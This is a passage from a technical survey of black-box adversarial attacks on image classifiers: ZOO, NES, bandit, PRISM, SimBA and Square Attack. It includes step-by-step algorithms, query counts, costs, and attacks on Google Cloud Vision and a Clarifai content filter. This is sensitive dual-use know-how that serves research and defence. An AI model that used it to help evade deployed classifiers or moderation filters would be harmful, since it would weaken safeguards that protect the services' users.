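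ZOO therefore uses coordinate descent, which updates a few numbers at a time without first estimating the full gradient. It picks 128 numbers at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, changes those numbers and repeats. The size of each change comes from Adam, a standard method for training neural networks that uses a running average of earlier slopes. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which adds an estimate of the curvature. It needs only one extra query per batch, but Adam usually worked faster and with less distortion.

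### Three economies for large images

Coordinate descent spreads the work over many small steps but does not reduce the number of values to examine. For ImageNet pictures, Chen and colleagues added three techniques to reduce that work.

ZOO's most effective way of reducing queries was probably to shrink the attack space. It optimises a noise image of 32 by 32 pixels, then enlarges it to 299 by 299 and adds it to the photograph, which keeps its full resolution. The noise has only 3,072 numbers, so estimating a complete set of slopes takes 6,144 queries, about 87 times fewer than at full resolution.

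Coarse noise may not be able to fool the classifier, so the hierarchical attack starts with 32 by 32 noise and enlarges it to 64 by 64, and later to 128 by 128, when progress slows. Each finer search starts from the coarser result.

ZOO uses importance sampling to choose which numbers to try. It divides the image into regions and samples more often from those where the noise has already changed a lot. These regions tend to be near the main object, since the corners of a photograph rarely matter much.

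Chen and colleagues tested these measures on a photograph of a bagel, on which an untargeted attack with 32-by-32 noise had failed. They made the task harder by requiring the model to classify the image as "grand piano". With all the measures in use, the attack first succeeded after 15,227 iterations. Without importance sampling it took 17,403, and without the hierarchical scheme it did not succeed within the 20,000 allowed. By the end of the successful run, the bagel's score had fallen to about 0.6% and the piano's had risen just above it. That was enough to make "grand piano" the top class because the rest of the probability was spread so thinly over the other 998 classes. This is the paper's only targeted result on ImageNet.

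### ZOO against white-box and substitute attacks

Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 200 random images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For targeted attacks, they took 100 images and attacked each one nine times, once for each wrong class. They compared ZOO with the original Carlini-Wagner attack and with the substitute-model method of Papernot and colleagues, using the Carlini-Wagner attack on the substitute. For each method, they reported the success rate, the average Euclidean distortion and the average time per attack.

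| Test | White-box Carlini-Wagner | ZOO with Adam | Substitute with Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%; 1.48; 0.48 min | 100%; 1.50; 1.38 min | 33.3%; 3.61; 0.76 min |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%; 2.01; 0.53 min | 98.9%; 1.99; 1.62 min | 26.7%; 5.27; 0.80 min |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%; 0.18; 0.20 min | 100%; 0.20; 3.43 min | 25.3%; 2.97; 0.47 min |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%; 0.38; 0.16 min | 96.8%; 0.40; 3.95 min | 5.3%; 5.74; 0.49 min |

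Training the substitute took another six to eight minutes, once for each dataset. A cruder attack on the substitute did better in some tests, with a 76.1% success rate for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, but it added much more noise.

On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 150 images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly. They used only the 32-by-32 noise and stopped after 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images with an average distortion of 1.20, while the white-box attack succeeded on all of them with an average distortion of 0.37. They reported no substitute result because they considered it impractical to train a substitute for such a large network.

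On the small images, an attacker with scores and many queries did almost as well as a white-box attacker who could read every parameter, and with nearly the same distortion. This is convincing evidence that keeping a network's parameters secret offers little protection if the network returns precise scores and allows unlimited queries.

ZOO's win over the substitute method is harder to interpret. The substitute had the same design as the target, which should have helped it, but its training began with only 150 images. Five rounds of adding synthetic images, each at most doubling the set, would give the target no more than 4,800 images to label. ZOO could use 256,000 queries in a single run of 1,000 iterations on one CIFAR-10 picture, and it could repeat the run up to nine times to find a good value of c. It also used the target's confidence scores, while the substitute method needed only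 labels. The experiment shows that ZOO is much better when queries are unlimited, but not which method is better for an attacker limited to five thousand.

### Why paid services were out of reach

Chen and colleagues ran the target on their own graphics card, so they reported the attack's running time in minutes rather than its query count, but the count can be calculated from the attack's settings. An ImageNet attack of 1,500 iterations, with 128 slopes per iteration and two queries per slope, uses 384,000 queries. The attack on the bagel image took about 3.9 million queries to first succeed. Under the 10,000-query limit later common in research, ZOO would have had to stop after 39 iterations.

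If a service charged one dollar per thousand queries and answered ten per second, attacking one ordinary photograph would cost $384 and take almost 11 hours. Attacking the bagel would cost about $3,900 and take four and a half days.

A real service would pose other problems too. Pixel values in these experiments span a range of 1, so a nudge of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image file. Saving the two nudged pictures in that format would usually make them identical, so the estimated slope would be zero. The attacker would need a larger h, which would give a rougher estimate. Services also tend to list only the most likely classes. "Grand piano" was not among the top five for the bagel image, so a service that returned only five scores would not have provided the score a targeted attack needed to start.

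Zhao and colleagues, one of whom had co-written ZOO, later acknowledged that attacks of this kind are usually inefficient when the number of queries is limited. Most of the queries go to examining each number in the image separately, which they avoided by estimating slopes along a few random directions that change the whole image at once.

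## Gradient estimates from random directions and the Google Cloud Vision attack, 2018

With two queries, an attacker can measure the slope of the loss along a random pattern that changes every number in the image. One measurement gives little information about any single pixel, but averaging a few dozen gives enough to guide an attack. LabSix, a research group run by MIT students, developed this idea in two papers. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) extended it to targets that return only labels.

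### A gradient from noise

The attack uses a version of natural evolution strategies, or NES, an existing search technique. It needs a quantity F(x) that the attacker wants to raise, here the score of the target class. NES replaces F with its average over slightly noisy copies of the image:

J(x) = E[F(x + σδ)]

Here δ holds one random number from a normal distribution for each number in the image, and σ sets the size of the noise. To find the gradient of this average, write θ for a noisy copy x + σδ and π(θ|x) for its probability density. J is then the integral of F(θ)π(θ|x), in which only π depends on x. Since ∇π equals π∇log π, the gradient is

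∇J(x) = ∫ F(θ) ∇π(θ|x) dθ = E[F(θ) ∇log π(θ|x)]

For normal noise, log π is −‖θ − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (θ − x)/σ², which equals δ/σ, so

∇J(x) = (1/σ) E[F(x + σδ) δ]

The right-hand side contains only scores from the model and noise that the attacker chose. The attacker can therefore query some noisy copies, multiply each noise pattern by the score its copy received, and average the results.

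In this form the estimate would be very erratic. The score of a noisy copy is almost the same as the score of the image itself, and that large constant would multiply every random pattern. LabSix therefore queried each pattern u together with its opposite, −u, so that the constant cancels. With n pairs, the estimate becomes

g = (1/n) Σ_i [F(x + σu_i) − F(x − σu_i)] / (2σ) · u_i

The fraction is the same symmetric difference that ZOO uses, but along a random direction. It approximates the slope of F along u_i, and multiplying by u_i converts that slope into a change to the image. Random patterns with hundreds of thousands of entries are almost at right angles to one another, so different pairs rarely measure the slope along similar directions.

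Take an image with only two pixels and a target score of 0.2000. Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1), which the attacker does not know, and σ is 0.001. Two pairs of queries might give the following:

| Pattern u | Score at x + σu | Score at x − σu | Slope | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.5) | 0.2025 | 0.1975 | 2.5 | (2.50, −1.25) |
| (0.5, 1.2) | 0.2027 | 0.1973 | 2.7 | (1.35, 3.24) |

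The average of the last column is about (1.93, 1.00). The first pair alone would have led the attacker to wrongly lower the second pixel, but the average has both signs right. ZOO would also have used four queries here and would have found the gradient exactly. Random directions are only better when an attack can succeed with far fewer patterns than there are pixels.

### The projected step

LabSix put the estimate into projected gradient descent, a standard white-box attack. To raise the target's score, each step is

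x_new = Π[x + η · sign(g)]

The sign function keeps only whether each entry of g is positive or negative, so every pixel value moves by the same amount, η, which was 0.01. The projection Π then moves any value outside the perturbation budget back to its edge. Suppose the two pixels were originally 0.400 and 0.700 and the attack has reached 0.445 and 0.720. The step takes them to 0.455 and 0.730. With a budget of 0.05, the projection returns the first to 0.450 and leaves the second unchanged.

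On ImageNet, LabSix used 50 noisy copies (25 pairs) per estimate, while an image for the Inception-v3 classifier contains 268,203 numbers. The cosine similarity between an estimate and the true gradient is therefore roughly √(25/268,203), or 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 a right angle. A single estimate is nearly all error. Only as an average over a great many noise patterns can the method "recover what the contribution of each individual pixel is", as Ilyas described it to IEEE Spectrum. The attack still works because the errors of successive estimates are mostly unrelated and partly cancel, while the small correct part adds up over hundreds of steps.

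*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) tested how accurate a gradient estimate must be for an attack to work. A one-step untargeted attack was given the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and random signs for the rest. With a budget of 0.05, it fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Since about half of the random signs were correct by chance, about 60% of all the signs were correct, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

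### Starting from the target class

A service that lists only its top few classes may not return a score for the target, as with ZOO's bagel photograph. LabSix's partial-information attack avoids this problem by starting from a picture of the target class, which the service already labels as the attacker wants:

1. Take a picture of the target class and move each of its numbers to within 0.5 of the corresponding number in the original image.
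2. Use NES to estimate which changes raise the target's score.
3. Take a step in that direction and clip the result to the distance currently allowed from the original.
4. If the target is still in the returned list, keep the result and reduce the allowed distance by 0.001. If it has dropped out, try a smaller step. If even the smallest step fails, widen the allowed distance a little and reduce it more slowly from then on.
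5. Stop when the distance is down to the perturbation budget and the target is the top class.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.90 in a picture of a dog and 0.20 in the original photograph of skiers. Limiting the distance from the original to 0.5 lowers the pixel to 0.70, and limiting it to 0.1 lowers the pixel to 0.30. By the end, a viewer sees skiers, although the service has returned the label "dog" throughout.

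The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, developed at about the same time, moves the same way but with random steps. LabSix instead used the score to choose steps that strengthen the target class before the next reduction. This makes the attack possible when the service returns only one label and its score, but it needs many queries. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 reductions. At 50 queries per gradient estimate, that is 22,500 queries even if no step fails.

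### Rebuilding a score from labels

If the service returns only labels, LabSix's attack estimates a continuous score from how robust an image's label is to noise. An image well inside the region that the classifier labels "dog" usually keeps that label under a little noise, but an image near the edge often loses it. Ilyas and colleagues describe this method in a blog post that shares the 2018 paper's title.

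The attack adds random noise of at most 0.001 to each number, makes 50 such copies, and counts how many receive the target label:

S(x) ≈ (copies with the target label) / 50

If 41 of 50 copies are labeled "dog", the substitute score is 0.82. If a small change to the image raises the count to 46, the score rises to 0.92, and the attacker knows that the change helped even though the image's own label stayed the same. For services that return a ranked list of k labels, each copy instead scores k minus the target's rank, so moving the target from fifth place to second also raises the score.

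The attack then proceeds as before, with S in place of the real score. The shrinking distance from the original helps because it keeps pushing the image towards the edge of the target region. Far from the edge, all 50 copies would keep their label and S would be 1 in every direction. The drawback is that one gradient estimate now takes 2,500 queries, because it needs the scores of 50 images and each score takes 50 queries.

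### What the score was worth

Ilyas and colleagues tested all three attacks on Inception-v3, with a random target class for each image and a budget of 0.05. They also reported that Clarifai charged upwards of $2.40 per thousand queries, after the first 2,500, for its detector of unsuitable images. The last column gives the price of the median attack at that rate, ignoring the initial allowance.

| What the attacker sees | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries | Cost at Clarifai's rate |
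|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the attacker sees the top score. Hiding it raised the median number of queries about 54-fold, whereas hiding the other 999 scores had raised it only about fourfold. The label-only test used a tenth as many images, so its figures are less certain, and the difference of 3.6 percentage points in success rate could easily be chance.

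Most of the 54-fold difference comes from LabSix's choice to reconstruct each score from 50 noisy copies, which alone multiplies the queries by 50. The comparison therefore measures how many queries the score saves an attacker who would otherwise reconstruct it this way. A better label-only method would reduce that saving. In a later test by Suya and colleagues, a label-only attack beat two attacks that used the top score, which suggests that such methods exist.

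Zhao and colleagues found a similar ratio in targeted attacks on ImageNet, where the label-only attack took 1.89 million queries, about 55 times the NES attack's 34,128. But their NES attacker saw every score, and they counted the label-only attack's queries only until its distortion matched that of ZOO's first success, so the two ratios are close partly by luck.

LabSix claimed that NES needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than ZOO, though the 2018 paper does not compare the two directly because they limit distortion in different ways. NES also needed fewer queries in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, but the gap was smaller than LabSix claimed. ZOO needed 62 times as many queries as NES for targeted attacks (2.11 million against 34,128) and about three times as many for untargeted attacks (15,631 against 4,785).

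The preprint reports the same 99.2% success rate on ImageNet with a mean of 24,780 queries, more than twice the later paper's median, which suggests that a minority of images needed far more queries than most. An attacker who can pick any image from a large collection will need closer to the median number or fewer, but one who has to alter a particular photograph may need many more.

The partial-information attack also worked when other researchers tested it. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, ran LabSix's code against four ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images each and at most 100,000 queries per image. The attack succeeded on 88% to 94% of the images and took between 28,875 and 44,158 queries on average. When they lowered the limit to 1,000 queries, it never succeeded.

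### Google Cloud Vision

Google Cloud Vision was a paid service that returned labels for any image a customer submitted. It gave LabSix much less information than a laboratory classifier would. The full list of several thousand labels was secret, and each query returned at most ten, with the number varying by image.

The scores were also hard to interpret. For the picture LabSix eventually produced, the service returned "dog" at 91%, "dog like mammal" at 87%, "snow" at 84% and six more labels at 50% or above. These add up to 634%, so they cannot be probabilities of competing classes. The margin loss is of little use with such scores, because "dog" can rise without "snow" falling. The partial-information attack only has to compare the "dog" score before and after a small change to the picture, so it needs neither a margin nor a calibrated score.

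The service labeled a photograph of two skiers with terms such as "skiing", but not "dog". LabSix started the attack from a photograph of a dog and produced an image that looks like the skiers but has "dog" as its top label. LabSix's *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) describes this as the first targeted attack the group knew of on a commercial classifier that returns only part of its output. The group put the images online so readers could test them on Google's demonstration page.

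The preprint also describes an untargeted attack on a photograph of rifles. Changing "rifle" to "firearm" would hardly count as a mistake, so Ilyas and colleagues lowered the highest score among labels similar in meaning to "gun". The altered image no longer received the original label. Press coverage, such as *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns* (Morris, 2017), focused on the label the service gave instead, which was probably "helicopter".

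Each demonstration attacked a single image with a perturbation budget of 0.1, twice that of the ImageNet tests. The demonstrations show that the attack could work on a live service with unfamiliar scores, but without a success rate or query count, they don't show how often it would work or how much it would cost. Juuti and colleagues later estimated that the skier image took about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries, which would have cost $26 at Google's prices in 2019.

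By March 2019 Google had retrained the service, and the altered image of the skiers no longer fooled it. Juuti and colleagues attacked the same photograph with a method that takes its directions from substitute models, aiming for the label "Canidae", the dog family. In January 2019 they needed about 400 queries with a perturbation budget of 0.05. By May the update had made new examples harder to produce, and they needed about 500 queries with a budget of 0.1, but the attack still cost only about $0.60. Google Cloud Vision remained a popular target, and researchers also tested SimBA, a random-search attack, on it in 2019.

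Morris also pointed out that LabSix had altered digital files, while a system such as a self-driving car works from much richer data. A printed picture in front of a camera would have to keep fooling the classifier as the angle and lighting changed, which is much harder than sending an exact file to a web service. The preprint tested a small part of this problem on Inception-v3 by producing ten images meant to fool the classifier at any rotation up to 30 degrees either way. They fooled it at 95.7% of random rotations on average, but each image took a mean of 3.78 million queries, or about $9,100 at Clarifai's rate.

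### Why larger images take more queries

The number of queries ZOO needs for a full gradient grows in proportion to the number of values in the image. NES can use any number of queries per estimate, but if the number of patterns stays the same while the image grows, each estimate captures a smaller share of the gradient and the attack needs more steps.

Optimisation theory has long suggested that this is hard to avoid. A gradient has d numbers, one for each dimension, while a query returns only one. According to *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023), all earlier guarantees for methods of this kind grew in proportion to d.

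Those guarantees say how many queries are enough, which leaves open whether a cleverer method could manage with far fewer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, settled this for one class of problems. They considered convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima, with a limit on how steep they can be. To get within α of the minimum with a probability of at least one half, any method needs at least

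c · d · min(d, 1/α²) / log[min(d, 1/α²)]

exact function values, where c is a constant. A method that reads gradients needs about 1/α² of them. For moderate accuracy, then, having only values multiplies the work by about d, apart from a logarithm, and neither randomness nor clever use of earlier answers removes that factor.

This result describes the worst case. An image classifier's loss is not convex, and an attacker only has to cross the nearest convenient boundary, not find a minimum. In practice, the number of queries grows much less with dimension than the bound might suggest. The NES preprint reports a mean of 4,910 queries for CIFAR-10 images and 24,780 for ImageNet images, a fivefold increase for images that contain 87 times as many numbers. Growth in proportion to d would have taken the ImageNet figure past 400,000. The comparison is not clean, however, because the two classifiers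 differ in more than image size.

One likely reason is that a classifier's loss changes much more along some directions than others. The 2023 paper replaces d in its guarantees with an "effective dimension", which can be much smaller when the function has this structure. An attacker who knows something about the structure in advance can use fewer queries.

### The bandit method

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues first asked whether another formula could beat NES. They proved that NES gives nearly the same estimate as least squares, a classical method for recovering an unknown list of numbers from a few measurements. With so few measurements, least squares is in a precise sense the best choice if the gradient could be anything. Any large improvement therefore has to come from knowing something about the gradient before measuring it.

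They identified two such facts. The first is that the gradient changes slowly during an attack. Along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet images, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the gradient at one step is a good first guess for the next. The second is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, just as they tend to have similar colours. Averaging the gradient over square tiles therefore leaves it pointing in much the same direction. With tiles ten pixels wide, the attacker has to find only about a hundredth as many numbers. ZOO's small noise image relied on the same similarity between neighbouring pixels.

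The attack keeps a running guess v at the gradient and corrects it a little at a time. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns the result of the action taken but not what the alternatives would have brought. With F now standing for the classifier's error on the true class, each round works as follows:

1. Move the image a short way along v.
2. Draw a random pattern u and form two slightly different guesses, v + δu and v − δu.
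3. Nudge the image along each guess and query the results.
4. Shift v towards whichever guess raised F more, by an amount proportional to the difference.

In symbols, the correction in step 4 is

v ← v + η · [F(x + h(v + δu)) − F(x + h(v − δu))] / (δh) · u

Here h is the length of the nudge, δ sets how far apart the two guesses are, and η sets the size of the correction. This simple form suits a limit on Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ version uses a slightly different update. The attack exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels by storing v as coarse tiles and enlarging it before nudging the image.

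NES uses 50 queries to make each new gradient estimate, then largely discards it. The bandit method uses two queries to improve its existing estimate, so it can update the image 25 times as often with the same number of queries.

Ilyas and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 ImageNet images, with untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 and a limit of 10,000 queries. For perturbations measured with the ℓ∞ norm, the results were:

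| Attack | Failures | Average queries, own successes | Average queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, similar steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, similar steps and pixels | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The bandit that uses only the similarity of successive steps averaged slightly more queries per successful attack than NES. Its average is higher because it also succeeded on about half of the images on which NES had failed, and those hard images took more queries. On the images where NES succeeded, this bandit needed 30% fewer queries than NES, and the full method needed about 60% fewer.

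With Euclidean distance instead, the bandit method had a failure rate of 15.5%, compared with 34.4% for NES. On the images that NES solved, the bandit method reduced the average from 2,938 queries to 999, a 2.9-fold reduction that is given as fivefold in the paper's text. None of these figures is comparable with the earlier paper's median of 11,550 queries, which was for targeted attacks with a much higher query limit. Zhao and colleagues also tested untargeted attacks and found a somewhat larger advantage, with 1,259 queries for the bandit method and 4,785 for NES. However, the bandit method succeeded on 94% of the images, while NES succeeded on all of them.

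### Directions from other models

A substitute model's gradient is another source of advance knowledge, and computing it requires no queries. PRISM, the attack that Juuti and colleagues used on Google's service, starts from a picture of the target class and moves towards the original, as LabSix's partial-information attack does. But it uses about ten publicly available networks to choose its directions, and in the laboratory tests it sent its first query only when the image was already within the perturbation budget.

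With a limit of 1,000 queries, PRISM succeeded on 69% of the images against Inception-v3, with a median of 11 queries. The NES version had always failed at that limit. Against three other networks, PRISM succeeded on 88% to 95% of the images, with medians of 8 to 10 queries. The conditions were favourable because the substitutes and targets had all been trained on ImageNet, and some had closely related designs. Google had trained its service on private data with different labels, which probably explains why the same approach needed hundreds of queries there.

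Substitutes are less reliable when the attacker cannot correct them. A single transferred example, tried without further queries, succeeded against Inception-v3 on only 12% of the images. When PRISM and its variant fail, Juuti and colleagues recommend NES, which is slow but does not depend on finding a similar model. Trying the methods in that order raised the success rate on Inception-v3 to 94%, with an average of about 13,500 queries.

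Later attacks have mostly confirmed that combining the two helps. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the score-based attacks that use a surrogate needed the fewest queries and the smallest perturbations, and one of them, MCG, performed best of all the score-based methods.

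## Random search: SimBA and Square Attack, 2019 and 2020

The NES and bandit attacks use many of their queries to estimate which way the loss falls fastest. In 2019 two groups showed that an attacker can skip the estimate, propose changes largely at random, and keep the ones that lower the loss. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) explains that this might work because the exact direction of each step doesn't matter much if an image lies close to a decision boundary. Hundreds of mediocre steps at one or two queries each can then use fewer queries in total than a few dozen better steps at 50 queries each.

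Random search also requires less information from the scores than gradient estimation does, because it depends only on which of two scores is lower, not on the size of the difference.

### SimBA

Guo and colleagues called their attack SimBA, short for Simple Black-box Attack, and wrote it in fewer than 20 lines of code. The untargeted version works as follows:

1. Query the original image and record the probability of its class.
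2. Pick a direction q at random from a fixed set, never using the same one twice.
3. Add ε·q to the image and query the result. If the probability fell, keep the change and go back to step 2.
4. If it did not fall, subtract ε·q instead and query again. Keep this change if the probability fell, and otherwise leave the image as it was.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out.

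Here ε is the length of one step, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.2, not the perturbation budget. A targeted attack instead keeps the changes that raise the probability of the chosen class.

Over a short distance the loss is nearly linear, so if adding q raises it, subtracting q will usually lower it. About half the directions should therefore take one query and the other half two, for an average of 1.5. Guo and colleagues measured an average between 1.4 and 1.5.

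The directions form an orthonormal basis, which means that each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. In the simplest basis, each direction is a single colour value of a single pixel. Directions at right angles can neither cancel nor reinforce one another, and this makes it possible to calculate how far the image has moved. After T steps the total change is

δ = α_1 q_1 + α_2 q_2 + … + α_T q_T

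where each α_t is ε, −ε or, if neither change helped, 0. The squared length of δ is the sum of α_s α_t (q_s · q_t) over all pairs of steps. The product q_s · q_t is 0 for two different directions and 1 for a direction with itself, so only the squares remain:

‖δ‖² = Σ_t α_t² ≤ T ε², and therefore ‖δ‖ ≤ ε√T

With steps of 0.2, 100 successful steps move the image a distance of 2.0, and 400 move it 4.0. If all 400 steps pointed the same way, they would move it 80. With steps twice as long, the image reaches the same distortion after a quarter as many steps.

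### Why smooth patterns work better

A second version, SimBA-DCT, replaces the single pixel values with cosine waves from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies, the broad, smooth waves, and adds finer ones only when those run out.

Smooth waves help, as the bandit method's tiles do, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Suppose the loss has slopes of 3, 3, 2 and 2 along four neighbouring pixels. A step along the first pixel alone has a slope of 3, while a step of the same length spread evenly over all four, in the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), has a slope of 5. The rapidly alternating direction (½, −½, ½, −½) has a slope of 0 because the effects cancel. The smooth directions contain most of the gradient, so an attacker who draws from them is more likely to pick a useful one.

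On ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, Guo and colleagues found that 98% of the low-frequency waves they sampled lowered the probability of the correct class when added or subtracted, compared with 73% of single pixel values. But low-frequency waves are not enough for every image. In targeted attacks, SimBA-DCT had still failed on a few per cent of the images after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image.

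### SimBA on ImageNet and Google Cloud Vision

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 images it had classified correctly. The table gives the average number of queries, the average Euclidean distortion and the success rate.

| Attack | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| LabSix's NES attack | 28,174; 8.27; 85.4% | 20,614; 11.39; 98.7% |
| Bandit | 5,251; 5.00; 80.5% | not tested |
| SimBA | 1,665; 3.98; 98.6% | 7,899; 9.53; 100% |
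| SimBA-DCT | 1,283; 3.06; 97.8% | 8,824; 7.04; 96.5% |

A few difficult images raise these averages a lot. The median untargeted attack took 944 queries with SimBA and 582 with SimBA-DCT. In targeted attacks the medians were 7,038 and 4,854, so SimBA-DCT needed fewer queries on a typical image even though its average was higher.

The NES row looks wrong because the attack took more queries to produce any wrong label than to produce a particular one, even though every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Guo and colleagues ran NES with its default settings, which probably did not suit the task, since untargeted NES attacks took far fewer queries in the test by Zhao and colleagues.

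SimBA also compares less favourably with the bandit method when both must stay within the same distortion limit. SimBA has no fixed perturbation budget, and its distortion grows until the label changes. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) counted an attack as a success only if it changed the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 5 and used at most 10,000 queries. Under these limits, SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of the images against a ResNet-50 and the bandit method failed on 6.8%, though SimBA-DCT used fewer queries when it succeeded (582 on average, against 939).

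SimBA's test on Google Cloud Vision was more informative than LabSix's demonstrations because it included a success rate. Guo and colleagues took 50 random images and tried to remove all three of each image's top-ranked labels. Their loss was the highest score that any of those labels still received. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries, which cost $7.50 at Google's price of $1.50 per thousand. A label-only attack succeeded on 25% with the same number of queries.

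Removing three labels is much easier than making the service report a dog in a picture of skiers. In the published example, the top labels for a picture of camera equipment changed from terms like "camera accessory" to "weapon" and "gun". The service had already given "gun" a score of 61% before the attack.

### Square Attack

SimBA moves in small steps and cannot undo a poor one, because no later direction overlaps with it. Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square Attack to use the whole perturbation budget from the first query and to overwrite its earlier choices freely. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, it works like this:

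1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε, choosing at random.
2. Place a square patch at a random position.
3. For each colour channel, choose at random whether to set the whole patch to ε above the original image or ε below it.
4. Query the result and keep the patch if the margin loss fell.
5. Repeat from step 2, shrinking the patch on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

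If a pixel value is 0.40 and ε is 0.05, the stripes change it to 0.35 or 0.45, and every later patch sets it to one of the same two numbers. Earlier researchers had noticed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually put almost every value at the edge of the budget. This pattern would be expected if the loss were linear in each pixel value, because the best change would move every value as far as possible in the direction that helps the attack.

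The first patches cover 5% of the image, or a square 50 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. This share halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries and four more times after that, so the last patches in a run of 10,000 queries are three pixels wide. Large patches make fast, rough progress early, and small ones can refine the result later without overwriting much of what has worked.

The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters across the image. A patch affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. A patch of 6 by 6 pixels fully covers a 3-by-3 filter in 16 positions. A strip of 3 by 12 has the same area but fully covers the filter in only 10 positions, and a strip of 2 by 18 is too narrow to cover it at all 3 pixels of its width. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given area, no shape fully covers the filter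 in more positions than a square or the shape closest to a square.

Changing every pixel in a patch in the same direction helps because the gradient varies little between neighbouring pixels. If the gradient is constant across a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, 100 changes of the same sign typically have about ten times the effect of 100 changes with random signs, which mostly cancel.

Andriushchenko and colleagues removed each choice in turn to measure how much it contributed. All the variants below fooled ResNet-50 on every image with a budget of 0.05.

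| Shape of change | Signs within each channel | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | Same | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | Same | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | Same | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Even the crudest variant needed fewer queries than the bandit method, which averaged 727 on the same network. So much of the improvement seems to come from searching only at the edge of the perturbation budget, regardless of the patch's shape.

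### Queries and success rates

The main comparison used untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with the same budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The SignHunter attack estimates only the sign of each slope. The table gives the failure rate, then the average and median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 3.4%; 957; 218 | 1.4%; 727; 136 | 2.0%; 394; 36 |
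| SignHunter | 1.0%; 471; 95 | 0.1%; 129; 39 | 0.3%; 95; 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%; 197; 24 | 0.0%; 73; 11 | 0.0%; 31; 1 |

The bandit method does better here than in its original paper, which reported 4.6% failures on Inception-v3. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that an error in the published code had selected the wrong test images, and corrected it before the comparison.

The median of 1 query on VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone changed the label of at least half the images. An attacker needs no confidence scores for that step. The scores matter for the remaining images, and they matter more on Inception-v3, where few attacks end after one query.

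A limit on Euclidean distance applies to the image as a whole, so Square Attack has to move part of the allowed change from one patch to another. Against ResNet-50, it failed on only 0.7% of the images. On the images where SimBA-DCT and the bandit method also succeeded, it averaged 287 queries, about half of SimBA-DCT's 563.

All of these figures are for untargeted attacks, where Andriushchenko and colleagues claim their clearest advantage. Targeted attacks need many more queries. SimBA needed almost five times as many to reach a chosen label as to reach any wrong label, and random stripes are very unlikely to make a model predict one particular class out of a thousand.

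### Gradient masking

Some defences make a classifier's gradient useless but leave its adversarial examples in place, which is called gradient masking. For example, a classifier might first round every pixel value to the nearest 0.1. A value of 0.42 then becomes 0.4, even after a tiny change in either direction. A white-box attacker computes a slope of zero, and so does ZOO, which changes each value by only 0.0001. Square Attack might change the value from 0.42 to 0.47, which rounds to 0.5 and changes the score.

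The problem was common in published defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were hard to use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts such gradients into three kinds: those that are missing or incorrect, as in the rounding example; those that are randomised; and those that explode or vanish over many rounds of computation.

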